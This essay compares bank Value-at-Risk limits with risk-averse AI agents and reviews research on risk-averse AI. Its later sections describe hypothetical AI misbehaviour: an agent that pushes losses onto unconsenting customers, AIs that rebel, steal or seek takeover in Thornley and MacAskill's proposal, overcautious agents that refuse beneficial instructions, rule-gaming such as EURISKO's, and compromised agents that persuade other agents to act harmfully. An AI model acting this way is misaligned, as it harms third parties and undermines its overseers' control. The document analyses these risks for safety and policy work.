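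- Banks' actual capital would have to follow the requirement. Most banks hold more than the minimum, so they have room to absorb a change.
- Lending would have to depend on banks' spare capital. In Spanish data, it had no significant effect on credit.

Saurina thought accounting rules were a more neglected source of the problem, especially rules that value assets at current prices when few people are trading.

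His argument is reasonable for loans but applies much less to trading. A VaR model that uses a year or two of prices does not average over a business cycle, and a trading desk at its limit has to reduce its position. His point about spare capital does apply to trading, since a bank well below its limit does not have to sell.

Persaud replied that models based on market prices will always make banks look safest at the top of a boom. Citibank, UBS and Merrill Lynch had ample capital by their own models a year before they urgently needed to raise more. He also questioned copying banks' models into regulation. Regulators are needed because market prices are sometimes badly wrong, so rules that depend on those prices will fail when they matter most.

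This is a strong argument that risk-based rules did not restrain the boom, but it does not show that they caused it. Without the 1996 rule, banks would probably have used similar models and might have held even less capital against trading losses. Poor mortgage lending and heavy reliance on short-term debt would have been dangerous with or without it.

### Jorion's defence of VaR

Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, argued that a large loss does not prove that risk management failed. A fund whose value moves half as much as the US share market should have lost about 19% in 2008, when the market lost 38%. Shares had lost 43% in 1931, so a good model would have allowed for such a year. Managers who chose that exposure made a business decision and then had bad luck. On this view, critics are wrong to treat VaR as a worst case.

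Jorion did conclude that the system at UBS was flawed, and he criticised false precision elsewhere. Deutsche Bank, for example, reported that it needed 13,611m euros of capital to cover a year's losses with 99.98% probability, or in all but one year in 5,000. Jorion thought the figure could be wrong by several billion euros.

He divided the failures into those that risk managers could have foreseen, such as badly estimated correlations, and those outside any reasonable scenario. He thought the second kind explained most of the failures in 2008, when regulators suddenly restricted short selling and Lehman's collapse spread losses through a network of contracts that nobody fully understood. He recommended stress tests, more responsive models and experienced risk managers.

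Jorion defends VaR more successfully against the complaint that it did not predict the crisis than against the complaint about feedback. He accepts the critics' central point that risk systems do not account for the effect of large sales on prices. He also says that low volatility from 2004 to 2006 led many institutions to enter 2007 with high leverage. The more responsive models he calls for could make that problem worse. Danielsson and colleagues replied after the crisis that models which ignore feedback underestimate risk in calm markets and overestimate it in a crisis. They wrote that such models may work on 99.9% of days, but that financial stability depends on the other 0.1%.

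### Margin calls since 2020

In more recent episodes, the main pressure to sell has come from margin requirements on funds. A clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and guarantees payment, collects margin to protect itself if one side defaults. International standards require this margin to cover losses with at least 99% probability, so it is calculated much like VaR. When volatility rises, the clearing house demands more margin, and a leveraged fund may have to sell assets to pay it.

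Danielsson and colleagues warned in 2011 that moving more derivatives to clearing houses could strengthen this feedback. A firm with two positions that cancel out faces little overall risk, but if the positions are at separate clearing houses, both clearing houses may demand more cash when volatility rises, whichever way prices move.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold even US government bonds to raise cash. The sellers included foreign governments, mutual funds, and hedge funds that had bought the bonds with borrowed money and sold futures against them. Clearing houses raised initial margin requirements by roughly $300bn that month. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1tn of government bonds in about four weeks to steady the market.

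Bank VaR limits also influenced supervisors' decisions. Exceptions were rising, which could have raised banks' multipliers and increased their capital charges by up to a third. On 30 March 2020, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase against capital they held for risks missing from their VaR models. On 16 April, the European Central Bank reduced another part of the multiplier so that banks could keep trading with customers. EU legislators later allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that were not caused by faults in a bank's model.

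Supervisors evidently thought the rule could amplify the crisis. Because they granted relief from it and the Federal Reserve bought assets, nobody can observe what the rule would have done without intervention.

The yen carry trade disrupted markets again in August 2024, after Japan's central bank raised interest rates and weak US employment figures followed. On 5 August the Nikkei index of Japanese shares fell by more than 12%. The Full FX's *What Does $250 Billion Buy?* quotes a BIS paper that attributes some of the volatility to "procyclical deleveraging and margin increases". FX Markets' *BIS says carry trade unwind is part of broader pattern* reports a BIS finding that hedge funds with many different strategies had spread the shock between markets. Markets recovered quickly, and DL News reports that the BIS thought investors had unwound only some of the trades.

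In April 2025 the US government announced much higher tariffs than investors had expected. US shares fell more than 10% in two days. The yield on ten-year government bonds then rose about half a percentage point within a week, although investors usually buy these bonds in a crisis. Roberto Perli, who manages the Federal Reserve's securities holdings, said a month later that hedge funds had unwound bets on the gap between government bond yields and swap rates. He saw no sign that they had abandoned the larger trade that had caused trouble in 2020. The market recovered without emergency purchases. As in August 2024, the leveraged investors most involved were funds rather than banks subject to the Basel rules.

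### How strong the evidence is

There is strong evidence that leveraged investors with similar positions can deepen a fall in prices by selling together. This has happened under several kinds of constraint, including portfolio insurance and margin calls, so VaR limits are enough to cause the problem, but it can also occur without them. There is also good evidence that VaR adjusted too slowly in 2007 and 2008 and gave little warning of the largest losses.

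The evidence partly supports the claim that banks' own VaR limits force them to sell. Japan in 2003 is the best example. The behaviour of US dealers in 2008 also fits the claim, but could be largely explained by their lenders withdrawing. VaR also rose slowly, which is evidence against a rapid spiral. The evidence also partly supports the idea that low measured risk encouraged leverage before 2007.

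It remains conjecture that VaR limits led banks to seek out positions that risked rare, large losses on a scale that mattered to the system. The broadest claim, that VaR regulation made crises worse, is also conjecture. Testing that claim would require a comparison with similar banks that had no such rule, and by the time of the 2007 crisis almost every large bank used VaR.

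## Where a single risk-averse AI agent resembles a bank under a limit

The evidence that VaR limits made crises worse is weak, but one of the mechanisms critics describe can operate without a crisis or many sellers. A single bank can meet a limit on its own loss by leaving someone else with a loss. A risk-averse AI agent can do the same if its objective doesn't take other people into account, although its reasons would differ from the bank's.

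### Matching the parts

| Bank | AI agent | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and loss on its own positions | The profit, reward or budget in its objective | Closely |
| VaR limit | A ceiling on the probability of a large own loss | Closely |
| VaR limit | An objective based on expected shortfall, or a concave utility function | Partly, since these also count the size of extreme losses |
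| Lenders, insurers, taxpayers and other holders of the same assets | Anyone whose losses the objective leaves out | Closely, though a developer can bring them in |
| Shareholders with limited liability | Usually nobody | Poorly |
| Supervisor | Developer or operator | Partly, since a developer can also rewrite the objective |

Which of the bank's problems an agent shares depends on its design. Losses hidden beyond a threshold are mainly a problem for agents with a cap on the probability of passing that threshold, as they are for banks under a VaR limit. Agents of any of the designs could leave losses with other people.

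### Keeping a risk or passing it on

Suppose an agent manages a company's software and its objective counts only the company's costs. All amounts here are in thousands of dollars. A new update has a 2% chance of failing. The agent can try it on the company's own servers, where a failure would cost the company 10. Or it can spend 0.3 to release the update straight to customers' computers, under terms that make the customers bear any loss, which would be 50 if the update failed. The table calls these options Keep and Shift.

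Under Keep, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of a 2% chance of losing 10 and a 3% chance of losing nothing, so the 95% expected shortfall is (2% × 10) / 5% = 4.

| | Keep | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average own loss | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Own expected shortfall | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Average outside loss | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average total loss | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Expected shortfall of the total loss | 4.0 | 20.3 |

A risk-neutral agent keeps the risk, because the average cost is 0.2 if it keeps the risk and 0.3 if it shifts it. An agent that minimises its own expected shortfall shifts the risk, because that lowers the shortfall from 4 to 0.3. The company's average cost rises by 0.1, but its customers lose 1 on average, so the combined average cost rises from 0.2 to 1.3.

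The agent doesn't have to be very cautious to do this. If it minimises a weighted average of its mean loss and its expected shortfall, a weight of 3% on the shortfall is enough to make it shift.

If the agent's objective includes the customers' losses, Shift has an expected shortfall of 20.3, and the agent keeps the risk instead. An agent that minimises its expected shortfall would keep the risk even if its objective included only a fifth of those losses.

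Shift is harmful because it makes the loss larger and leaves it with people who have not agreed to bear it. Passing on a risk is not harmful in itself. If the agent could insure the company against the loss of 10 for 0.25, it would prefer that to Shift, and the insurer would have agreed to bear the risk. Shift costs only 0.3 because nobody pays the customers. If they understood the terms, they would want at least 1 for accepting a 2% chance of losing 50.

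Some developers already include harm to others in an objective based on expected shortfall. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues. To reduce rare but harmful outputs, they trained a language model to improve its worst-scoring answers instead of its average answer. If the scoring gives harmful text a low reward, the model's caution about its own reward also protects readers, but only from harms that the scoring detects.

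### How a limit produces caution

A developer may prefer to limit an agent's risk without changing anything else about its goal. The agent then has to minimise its average loss while keeping its expected shortfall at or below a limit. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results, a standard way to solve this problem is to minimise a single quantity:

average own loss + λ × (own expected shortfall − limit)

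The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for risk. The training algorithm raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the agent is under the limit. A risk-neutral bank under a value-at-risk limit behaves as if it were risk-averse for the same mathematical reason.

In the software example, a limit of 5 has no effect because Keep has a shortfall of 4, so λ stays at zero and the agent keeps the risk. If the limit is 1, Keep exceeds it and λ rises. The agent switches to Shift when λ passes about 0.027. With λ at 0.1, for instance, Keep's total is 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 and Shift's is lower, at 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33. These totals leave out the limit term, which is the same for both.

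A stricter limit only gives the agent a stronger reason to shift, because this calculation does not include the customers' loss of 50.

A limit and a built-in dislike of risk can still lead to different behaviour. A bank has a reason to make its VaR look lower, as JPMorgan's traders did when they pressed for a new model in 2012. An agent under a limit could likewise gain from errors that understate its risk, but an agent that dislikes losses has no reason to deceive itself about them. A bank can also take more risk as soon as its limit loosens, whereas training changes the agent itself, so some caution may remain after the developer removes the limit.

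### When the agent's caution protects others

The same agent may protect people its objective leaves out. Suppose it can move the company's database to a cheaper system. The move saves 1 whatever happens, but it has a 1% chance of corrupting the data, which would cost the company 30 and its customers 100.

| | Decline | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Average own gain | 0 | 0.7 |
| Own expected shortfall | 0 | 5.0 |
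| Average outside loss | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average total gain | 0 | −0.3 |

A risk-neutral agent accepts because it gains 0.7 on average. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of a 1% chance of a net loss of 29 and a 4% chance of a gain of 1, so the expected shortfall is 5. The risk-averse agent therefore declines, and the customers avoid an average loss of 1 even though the agent's objective does not refer to them.

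In the database case, the company and its customers lose money in the same accident, so avoiding the accident helps both. In the update case, the agent can separate the two losses and keep the smaller one away from the company by creating a larger one elsewhere. In both cases caution makes the agent choose the option with the lower own shortfall. On average, this choice benefits everyone taken together only if:

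reduction in average outside loss > increase in the agent's average own cost

Declining the database move reduces the average outside loss by 1 and costs the company 0.7 in lost savings, so the condition holds. Shifting the update raises the average outside loss by 1 and costs the company 0.1, so the condition fails. If the corrupted data would have cost customers only 50, declining would have reduced their average loss by 0.5 at a cost of 0.7 to the company, and the agent would have been too cautious even though it protected them.

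Bank limits have a similar double effect. In Daníelsson and Zigrand's model, a limit that restrains a risk-tolerant institution's borrowing also protects everyone who depends on the firms it part-owns. Whether an agent's risk aversion protects other people or shifts losses onto them depends on the options it has, and one agent may face both kinds of choice in a day. An agent that can write contract terms, choose where to run software or decide whom to tell about a fault has more ways to pass on a loss than one that can only accept or refuse a task.

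### The proposal to make AIs risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, makes a detailed case for agents of this kind. They worry that future AIs might be misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and might rebel because they have little to lose. They propose paying AIs for their work and training them so that each additional dollar matters less to them. A misaligned AI should then prefer a small but likely payment to a less likely takeover.

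They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which an agent's attitude to a given gamble is the same however rich it is. Its utility from wealth w is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The coefficient α sets the degree of risk aversion. In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, and the AI prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Utility can never exceed 1, so even control of the universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than a few hundred dollars.

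Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed, and that humans have a 51% chance of paying what they promise if it cooperates. Rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5. A payment of $394 has a utility of just over 0.98, and 51% of that is just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe.

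The AI's level of risk aversion does not need to be exact. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the required offer would rise to about $3.94m, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be an affordable price for a very capable AI's work.

Too much risk aversion creates a different danger. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of only 0.09, so the AI cooperates. If α is above about 0.07, the AI prefers the near-certain $10 and steals it. This resembles the choice of Shift, because extra caution about the AI's own result makes it choose an option that harms somebody else. They treat the example as a reason to avoid very high values of α.

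An AI with a moderate α can still behave the same way when passing on a loss is cheap enough. With α at 0.01, it would pay at most about 21 cents to avoid a 2% chance of losing $10, so it would refuse to pay 30 cents to pass the risk on. If every amount is ten times larger, it would pay up to $3.38 to avoid a 2% chance of losing $100. It would then pay $3 to pass the risk on, leaving somebody else with a 2% chance of losing $500.

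### Pay and the agent's own money

This example applies only when the money at risk belongs to the AI. The AIs in the proposal are risk-averse about resources under their own control, but the paper argues that the right pay can give them any attitude to risking an employer's money. It compares them to hedge-fund traders, who are cautious with their own wealth but receive bonuses designed to make them closer to risk-neutral about the fund's.

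A simple version of the payment formula that Thornley and MacAskill derive for training shows how this could work:

pay = (1/α) × ln(1 / (1 − k × profit))

With α at 0.01 and k at 0.9 per million dollars of profit, the AI earns about $60 for a profit of $500,000 and $230 for a profit of $1m. The larger bonus is almost four times the smaller, which exactly offsets the declining value of each extra dollar to the AI, so it is indifferent between a certain $500,000 for the fund and a coin flip between $1m and nothing.

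The formula also requires the AI to pay a fine of about $64 if the fund loses $1m. If the AI has no money to pay it, a large loss leaves the AI no worse off than if the fund breaks even, so it has the same reason to gamble as a trader with limited liability.

This kind of pay gives the AI the fund's incentives, including any incentive to disregard harm to other people. If a trade earns the fund $1m and costs outsiders $5m, the formula still rewards the AI for the full $1m profit. A formula based on profit minus outsiders' losses would give the AI a reason to avoid the trade, but somebody would have to measure those losses.

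### What the proposal claims about harm to others

Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion would make a takeover, which could cause enormous losses to others, less attractive to an AI. They present risk aversion as one line of defence among several, and they do not claim that it would keep AIs from causing smaller harms to third parties. They point out that an AI that is risk-averse about resources could in principle still cheat on tasks, and that developers would need to test whether training AIs to cheat also makes them less risk-averse.

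The pay itself could provide some protection against smaller harms. Under one proposed basic deal, an AI keeps its wage as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. Risk aversion makes the threat of losing that wage a strong deterrent. An AI with a risk-aversion parameter α of 0.01 and future pay worth $394 would give up about $41 to avoid a 1% chance of losing that pay, whereas a risk-neutral AI would give up only $3.94.

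But the deterrent depends on the AI's pay and its chance of getting caught, not on the size of the harm. If the chance of detection is 1% either way, the AI has as much reason to avoid causing $1,000 of damage as $1m. If it expects nobody to notice, its pay gives it no reason to avoid either.

A risk-averse AI could also seek a takeover to make its own future safer. This would be an extreme form of Shift, in which the AI reduces its own risk at everyone else's expense. Thornley and MacAskill consider two versions of this objection.

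In one example, an AI faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that is terrible by its own standards, unless it takes over. An attempted takeover succeeds half the time, so trying reduces the chance to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but the AI expects to receive its payment 51% of the time. It can use the payment to offset a little of the damage, so the chance of a catastrophe with nothing to offset it is only 9.8%.

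With this utility function, an extra $394 makes any loss about 51 times less bad in utility terms, no matter how large the loss, so the money matters even in a catastrophe. The AI therefore prefers to cooperate, though only narrowly. The argument depends on the AI expecting to still receive its pay during the catastrophe and be able to use it. If the catastrophe would make money useless, cooperating would offset none of the loss and the AI would have a strong reason to rebel.

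The other version concerns uncertainty about the distant future. Suppose the AI wants paperclips. Small actions can have large and unpredictable effects on how many paperclips people eventually make, and an AI that controlled the world could remove much of this uncertainty. Thornley and MacAskill show that very little extra pay outweighs this attraction, because uncertainty also makes a failed rebellion worse. If a takeover would yield 1,000 paperclips, the payment must be worth at least 392.95 paperclips when the future is predictable. A payment worth slightly more than 393.18 is always enough, however unpredictable the future becomes.

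Both replies assume that the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident that rebellion would succeed for any deal to work, and they hope to get useful safety work from weaker AIs first. An AI with a high α will choose whichever option looks most reliable for itself, so they plan to make cooperation look more reliable than the alternatives.

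They also concede that a problem remains when the AI does care about other people. A risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raised the chance of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Paying the AI reduces the problem. If it is 90% sure that it could receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will tolerate an instruction that makes the catastrophe about ten times more likely. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

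They therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with maximising welfare without restriction, and to require respect for rules, laws and human instructions. Counting outside losses settles the choice between Keep and Shift, but a complete objective of this kind could still make an agent dangerously cautious on other people's behalf.

### Whether trained caution carries over

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the proposal needs the AI to stay cautious when it could gain an enormous amount. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes. They then tested whether it stayed risk-averse when offered hypothetical gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

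Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2% of the highest-stakes cases. Training on worked answers worked best, raising this to around 70% whether or not the training included questions with several equally good options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in models of other sizes and from other companies, but concluded that the caution was not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

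Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character. They wrote a short "constitution" describing an AI that is cautious about its own resources. One copy of the model read the constitution and acted as a teacher, and another copy learned to answer the same way without seeing it. The training used 960 open-ended situations and none of the numerical menus that appeared in the tests.

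They also tested the models on resources other than the AI's own money. The table shows how often Google's Gemma-4-31B chose the option that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose. It compares the best constitution with tie training, the version of Zhang and colleagues' training on worked answers that includes equally good options.

| What is at stake | Before training | Best constitution | Tie training |
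|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own money, at the highest stakes | 2.5% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| The AI's own computing time | 23.3% | 81.3% | 54.4% |
| A user's money | 21.3% | 26.0% | 80.7% |
| Lives saved | 14.7% | 14.7% | 34.7% |

With the constitution, the model became very cautious about its own resources but barely more cautious about a user's money or about lives. This was partly deliberate, since the constitution includes the statement "My caution applies to my own resources, not everyone else's" and an instruction to follow users' own preferences about risk. Tie training included no such instruction, and much more of the caution carried over to the user's money.

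The boundary was less sharp in a smaller Gemma model, where the best constitution raised the rate for a user's money from 23.3% to 57.3% and for lives from 16% to 32%. In two Qwen models, constitutions produced much less caution of any kind. Developers can apparently influence whose losses a model is cautious about, but not yet very precisely.

A model can score low for lives and still care about people. The test applies the same utility function to lives as to dollars, and under that function saving 40 people for certain is better than an even chance of saving 100. A model that cares about human life could reasonably choose the gamble, because it saves 50 people on average.

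Dhoot and colleagues found that, after training, the larger Gemma model turned down favourable gambles more often, which is the excess caution that Thornley and MacAskill warn about. The overcautious choice is labelled "stealing" in the tests, but it only means taking a surer, smaller prize, and nobody loses by it. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. If agents behaved this way in practice, the threat of losing future pay would deter them less.

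Caution and concern for others may also develop together. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reports a study of 50 language models, which found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. A model that became cautious in this way might also avoid shifting losses onto people. But the result does not show that training a model to be cautious makes it more ethical, and a model trained only to be cautious about resources may not develop concern for others.

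No model in these experiments could choose between bearing a loss and passing it to someone else, so the experiments provide no evidence that risk-averse agents shift losses. The prediction that they do comes from calculations that assume an agent's objective ignores other people, and language models do not follow such objectives exactly.

### Where the comparison fails

Limited liability gave a bank's owners a reason to risk rare, extreme losses. An AI agent usually has no such owners, and a risk-averse agent dislikes extreme losses to itself. It would shift a loss onto others to avoid risk, whereas the bank's owners wanted to take more risk.

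An AI agent could still have something like limited liability. If it can lose no more than its accumulated pay, or if its developers cap the penalty for a single failure, it has no reason of its own to care about losses beyond that point. The agent's employer may also have limited liability, in which case an agent that maximises the value of the employer's shares has the same reason to gamble as a bank's owners.

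A developer has more control over an AI agent than a supervisor has over a bank. Supervisors have to take a bank's desire for profit as given and can only restrict how the bank pursues it. Developers can change the agent's goal, retrain it and test it thousands of times on the same choice. The method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* also lets an operator adjust a model's risk aversion while using it. But a developer who wants the agent's goal to include losses to outsiders has to know about those losses first, and training may not produce exactly the goal the developer intended.

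Banks also deal mostly with people who know they are taking a risk. A lender can demand a higher interest rate, and an insurer can refuse to sell protection. The customers in the software example may not know that an agent chose to put them at risk, in which case they cannot ask for compensation. In this respect, an AI agent could shift losses more easily than a bank.

A bank and its counterparties measure their losses in money, so they can add them up and compensate whoever bears them. An AI agent might instead expose private messages, delete someone's work or cause an injury. A developer who wants the objective to include these harms has to decide how many dollars each is worth, or prohibit some actions no matter how much money they would save.

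## Whether many AI agents would amplify shocks together

One agent can pass a loss to somebody else without any help. A spiral like the one in which banks force each other to sell needs many participants and three conditions:

- The participants depend on the same market or resource, and what each of them does changes its state for the others.
- They have similar models or limits, so one event makes many of them react at once and in the same direction.
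- Their reactions worsen the condition they are reacting to.

If similar agents' reactions don't make things worse, the agents can still all be harmed at the same time, but they don't add to one another's harm.

AI agents that trade securities share a market by definition. Economists mostly argue about whether these agents would be similar enough to sell at the same time.

### Why AI traders might behave alike

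Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, extended the earlier criticism of value-at-risk to AI. They expect AI to do well at a bank's everyday risk control, where data are plentiful and the rules are clear, but badly at preventing crises. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis only one year in 43, and each crisis differs from the last in important ways. A system that learns from past data therefore has few crises to learn from, and the next one may come from a weakness that none of them involved.

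Most financial institutions want the highest profit possible within their risk limits. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that as AI measures risk more accurately, it will move each institution closer to its best portfolio, and so closer to the other institutions' portfolios. This could happen even if some institutions remain bolder than others, because their AI systems will use the same public data and methods. Good results in calm years will also encourage the institutions to take more risk. When an event occurs that none of these systems predicted, they will all change their portfolios in the same way at the same time.

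A few risk systems, including RiskMetrics, already dominate the industry. The paper's main historical example is the summer of 2007, when funds that traded by algorithm unexpectedly sold together and triggered further sales. The episode shows that separately designed algorithms can act alike. But many of those funds had borrowed heavily, so some of the selling was forced. Their methods were also much simpler than today's language models.

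Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability*, add a commercial reason why AI systems may be similar. The computing power, skilled staff and data needed for a powerful system are scarce, so a few large vendors may end up supplying most of the industry. If supervisors rely on the same system, they may notice a weakness only after a crisis has begun.

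Danielsson and Uthemann also worry that AI could speed up bank runs, leaving central banks less time to step in. In a run, each depositor has more reason to withdraw when others are withdrawing. This can happen even when everybody is fully rational, so the two expect AI systems to be prone to runs too, perhaps more than people are.

AI agents may also get around the rules meant to restrain them. Both papers use the example of EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could manoeuvre. The rules did not forbid this, since nobody expects an admiral to do it. An agent under a risk limit could similarly look for a gap in it, and would need to find only one, while a supervisor has to watch the whole system. Daníelsson and colleagues also cite work by Calvano and others on pricing algorithms that learned independently and kept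 prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate.

These arguments rest on incentives and the nature of the data, and neither paper measures how similar real AI systems are. Competition also gives funds a reason to pay for models that find different trades, because a trade that every fund has already made earns little. That reason is much weaker in risk control, because a bank gains little from an unusual estimate of its VaR.

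Financial authorities have raised the same concerns, mostly as possibilities. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes a Bank of England staff blog warning that if several firms traded with opaque models, neither they nor supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, listed correlated markets and dependence on a few suppliers among the main vulnerabilities AI could create. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock.

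### A model of agents that share a fault

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) worked out mathematically what happens when many agents run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but their paper is preliminary and does not represent the System's views. They chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics rather than estimating them from data.

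In their basic model, the harm that agent k causes is:

harmₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ

J is the harm from a fault in the shared model, and it equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The exposure aₖ averages 1 across the agents. The last term, ξₖ, is the harm from the agent's own mistakes. It averages μ and is independent of the fault and of other agents' mistakes.

Mistakes that agents make independently tend to average out across a large group. Nagaraj and Lee model the harm from these mistakes with an exponential distribution whose mean, μ, is 0.15. If the agents had no shared fault, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent (its mean over the worst 5% of outcomes) would be about 0.60 for one agent, 0.18 for a hundred and 0.16 for 2,048.

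The shared fault does not average out. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall approaches:

Mp / (1 − τ) + μ

Here τ is the confidence level, 95%, and the formula holds when p is at most 1 − τ. If M is 1 and p is 3%, the expected shortfall is 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the average harm is 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752.

The figure of 0.75 is the average harm per agent across the worst 5% of outcomes. The fault occurs in three-fifths of these outcomes, where the harm averages 1.15 per agent, and in the other two-fifths the harm is 0.15. Adding agents cannot lower the figure because the fault affects the new ones too. If only half the agents used the faulty model, and the rest had no shared fault, the floor would fall to 0.45.

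The same mathematics describes a bank whose borrowers all default more often in a recession. It proves that a shared fault creates a floor, but the floor's size depends entirely on p and M, which nobody has estimated for real foundation models. The agents in this basic version also do not react to each other, so the floor leaves out any harm that would build up as they did.

### When faults spread and agents follow each other

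Nagaraj and Lee then let a fault pass from one agent to another, for example through a shared password or software tool. Each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the fault along each link with probability q. Early in the spread, each compromised agent therefore compromises an average of β = cq others.

If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, it may become very large, and it then reaches a share S of all agents given by:

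S = 1 − e^(−βS)

| β | Share of agents in a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Close to 0 |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

A small change near the threshold therefore matters a great deal. These results are for a very large network with random links and an outbreak that starts in one place.

Persuasion is a second route by which a fault can spread between agents that write to each other. A compromised agent can ask another agent to do something harmful and make the request look authorised, and the other agent may then do it with its own legitimate permissions. If technical links give a β of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. An operator who looked only at the technical links might conclude that the system is safe. Adding the two values is correct only if a persuaded agent spreads the fault by both routes. If persuaded agents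 can only persuade others, a large outbreak requires one of the two values to exceed 1 by itself.

The last version adds deference. Each agent looks at what the others are doing and copies a fraction λ of their average harm:

harmₖ = aₖJ + λ × (average harm of the other agents) + ξₖ

Each agent's behaviour now depends on everyone else's, so average harm is a fixed point, as volatility is in the model of bank limits. It equals (J + average own harm) / (1 − λ). With λ at 0.6, deference multiplies average harm by 2.5 and raises the floor from 0.75 to 1.875.

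If λ is constant and there is no shared fault, deference raises the average harm but creates no extra risk of a bad outcome when there are many agents. The result changes if agents defer more in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which λ is 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.6 in the 3% of cases when conditions are bad. Even though every agent runs on a different model and their own mistakes are independent, the expected shortfall is 0.292, against an average harm of 0.173, because all the agents start copying more at the same time. They call the assumption that agents defer more under stress a conjecture, and they know of no experiment that has tested it on AI agents.

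### Experiments on herding and trading

People sometimes follow a crowd for good reasons. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, each trader gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and the price has not yet moved. Two traders buy, presumably because their tips were favourable. A third trader with an unfavourable tip should still buy, because two favourable tips and one unfavourable tip imply a 70% chance that the asset is good. Later traders face the same choice, so all of them may buy even if the first two tips were wrong. Economists call this an information cascade.

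In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a preliminary Federal Reserve staff working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments of this kind with language models. Nagaraj and the same Lee compare the results with those of finance professionals in one of the original experiments.

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that follow private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
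| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | About 20% |

The models therefore herded less than people. When instructed to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when this was profitable, though they still missed most such opportunities. They also joined more cascades that lost money. An operator's instructions can evidently change how much an agent defers to others.

In another version, Hansen and Lee coloured good news red and bad news green. About a quarter of the models' decisions were then plain errors, such as buying on bad news, even though the prompt stated all the probabilities correctly. The models had apparently learned the human convention that red means bad. Agents that had learned the same convention could all misread the same display.

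Traders who herd less may still make correlated trades. Traders in a cascade behave alike because they copy each other, but AI traders running on the same model could also behave alike because they interpret the same news in the same way. An experiment that gives each agent a separate tip cannot detect this. It also does not force an agent to sell after a loss, as a bank under a VaR limit may have to.

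Liu, who discussed the paper at a Dallas Fed conference, noted that AI could in theory increase or reduce herding, and that the effect on stability could also be positive or negative. Herding can help a market when the crowd has useful information. Hansen and Lee accept this but think that even rational herding could affect financial stability.

Experiments with whole markets are less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models trading in asset markets, concludes that models trying to maximise their earnings can use sophisticated strategies but may also make prices more volatile. It is hard to predict whether such a market will produce a bubble. Hansen and Lee cite earlier work on correlated AI trading, including Dou and colleagues on collusion between AI traders. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) examines how simulated agents fail to coordinate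 in simplified financial settings, and warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

The kind of AI matters too. In an interview, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) thought language models would probably respond differently to swing pricing than Q-learners, simpler programs that learn by trial and error. Swing pricing makes investors who leave a fund pay for the trading costs they cause. The researchers also warned that agents that behave well individually can still produce bad results as a group.

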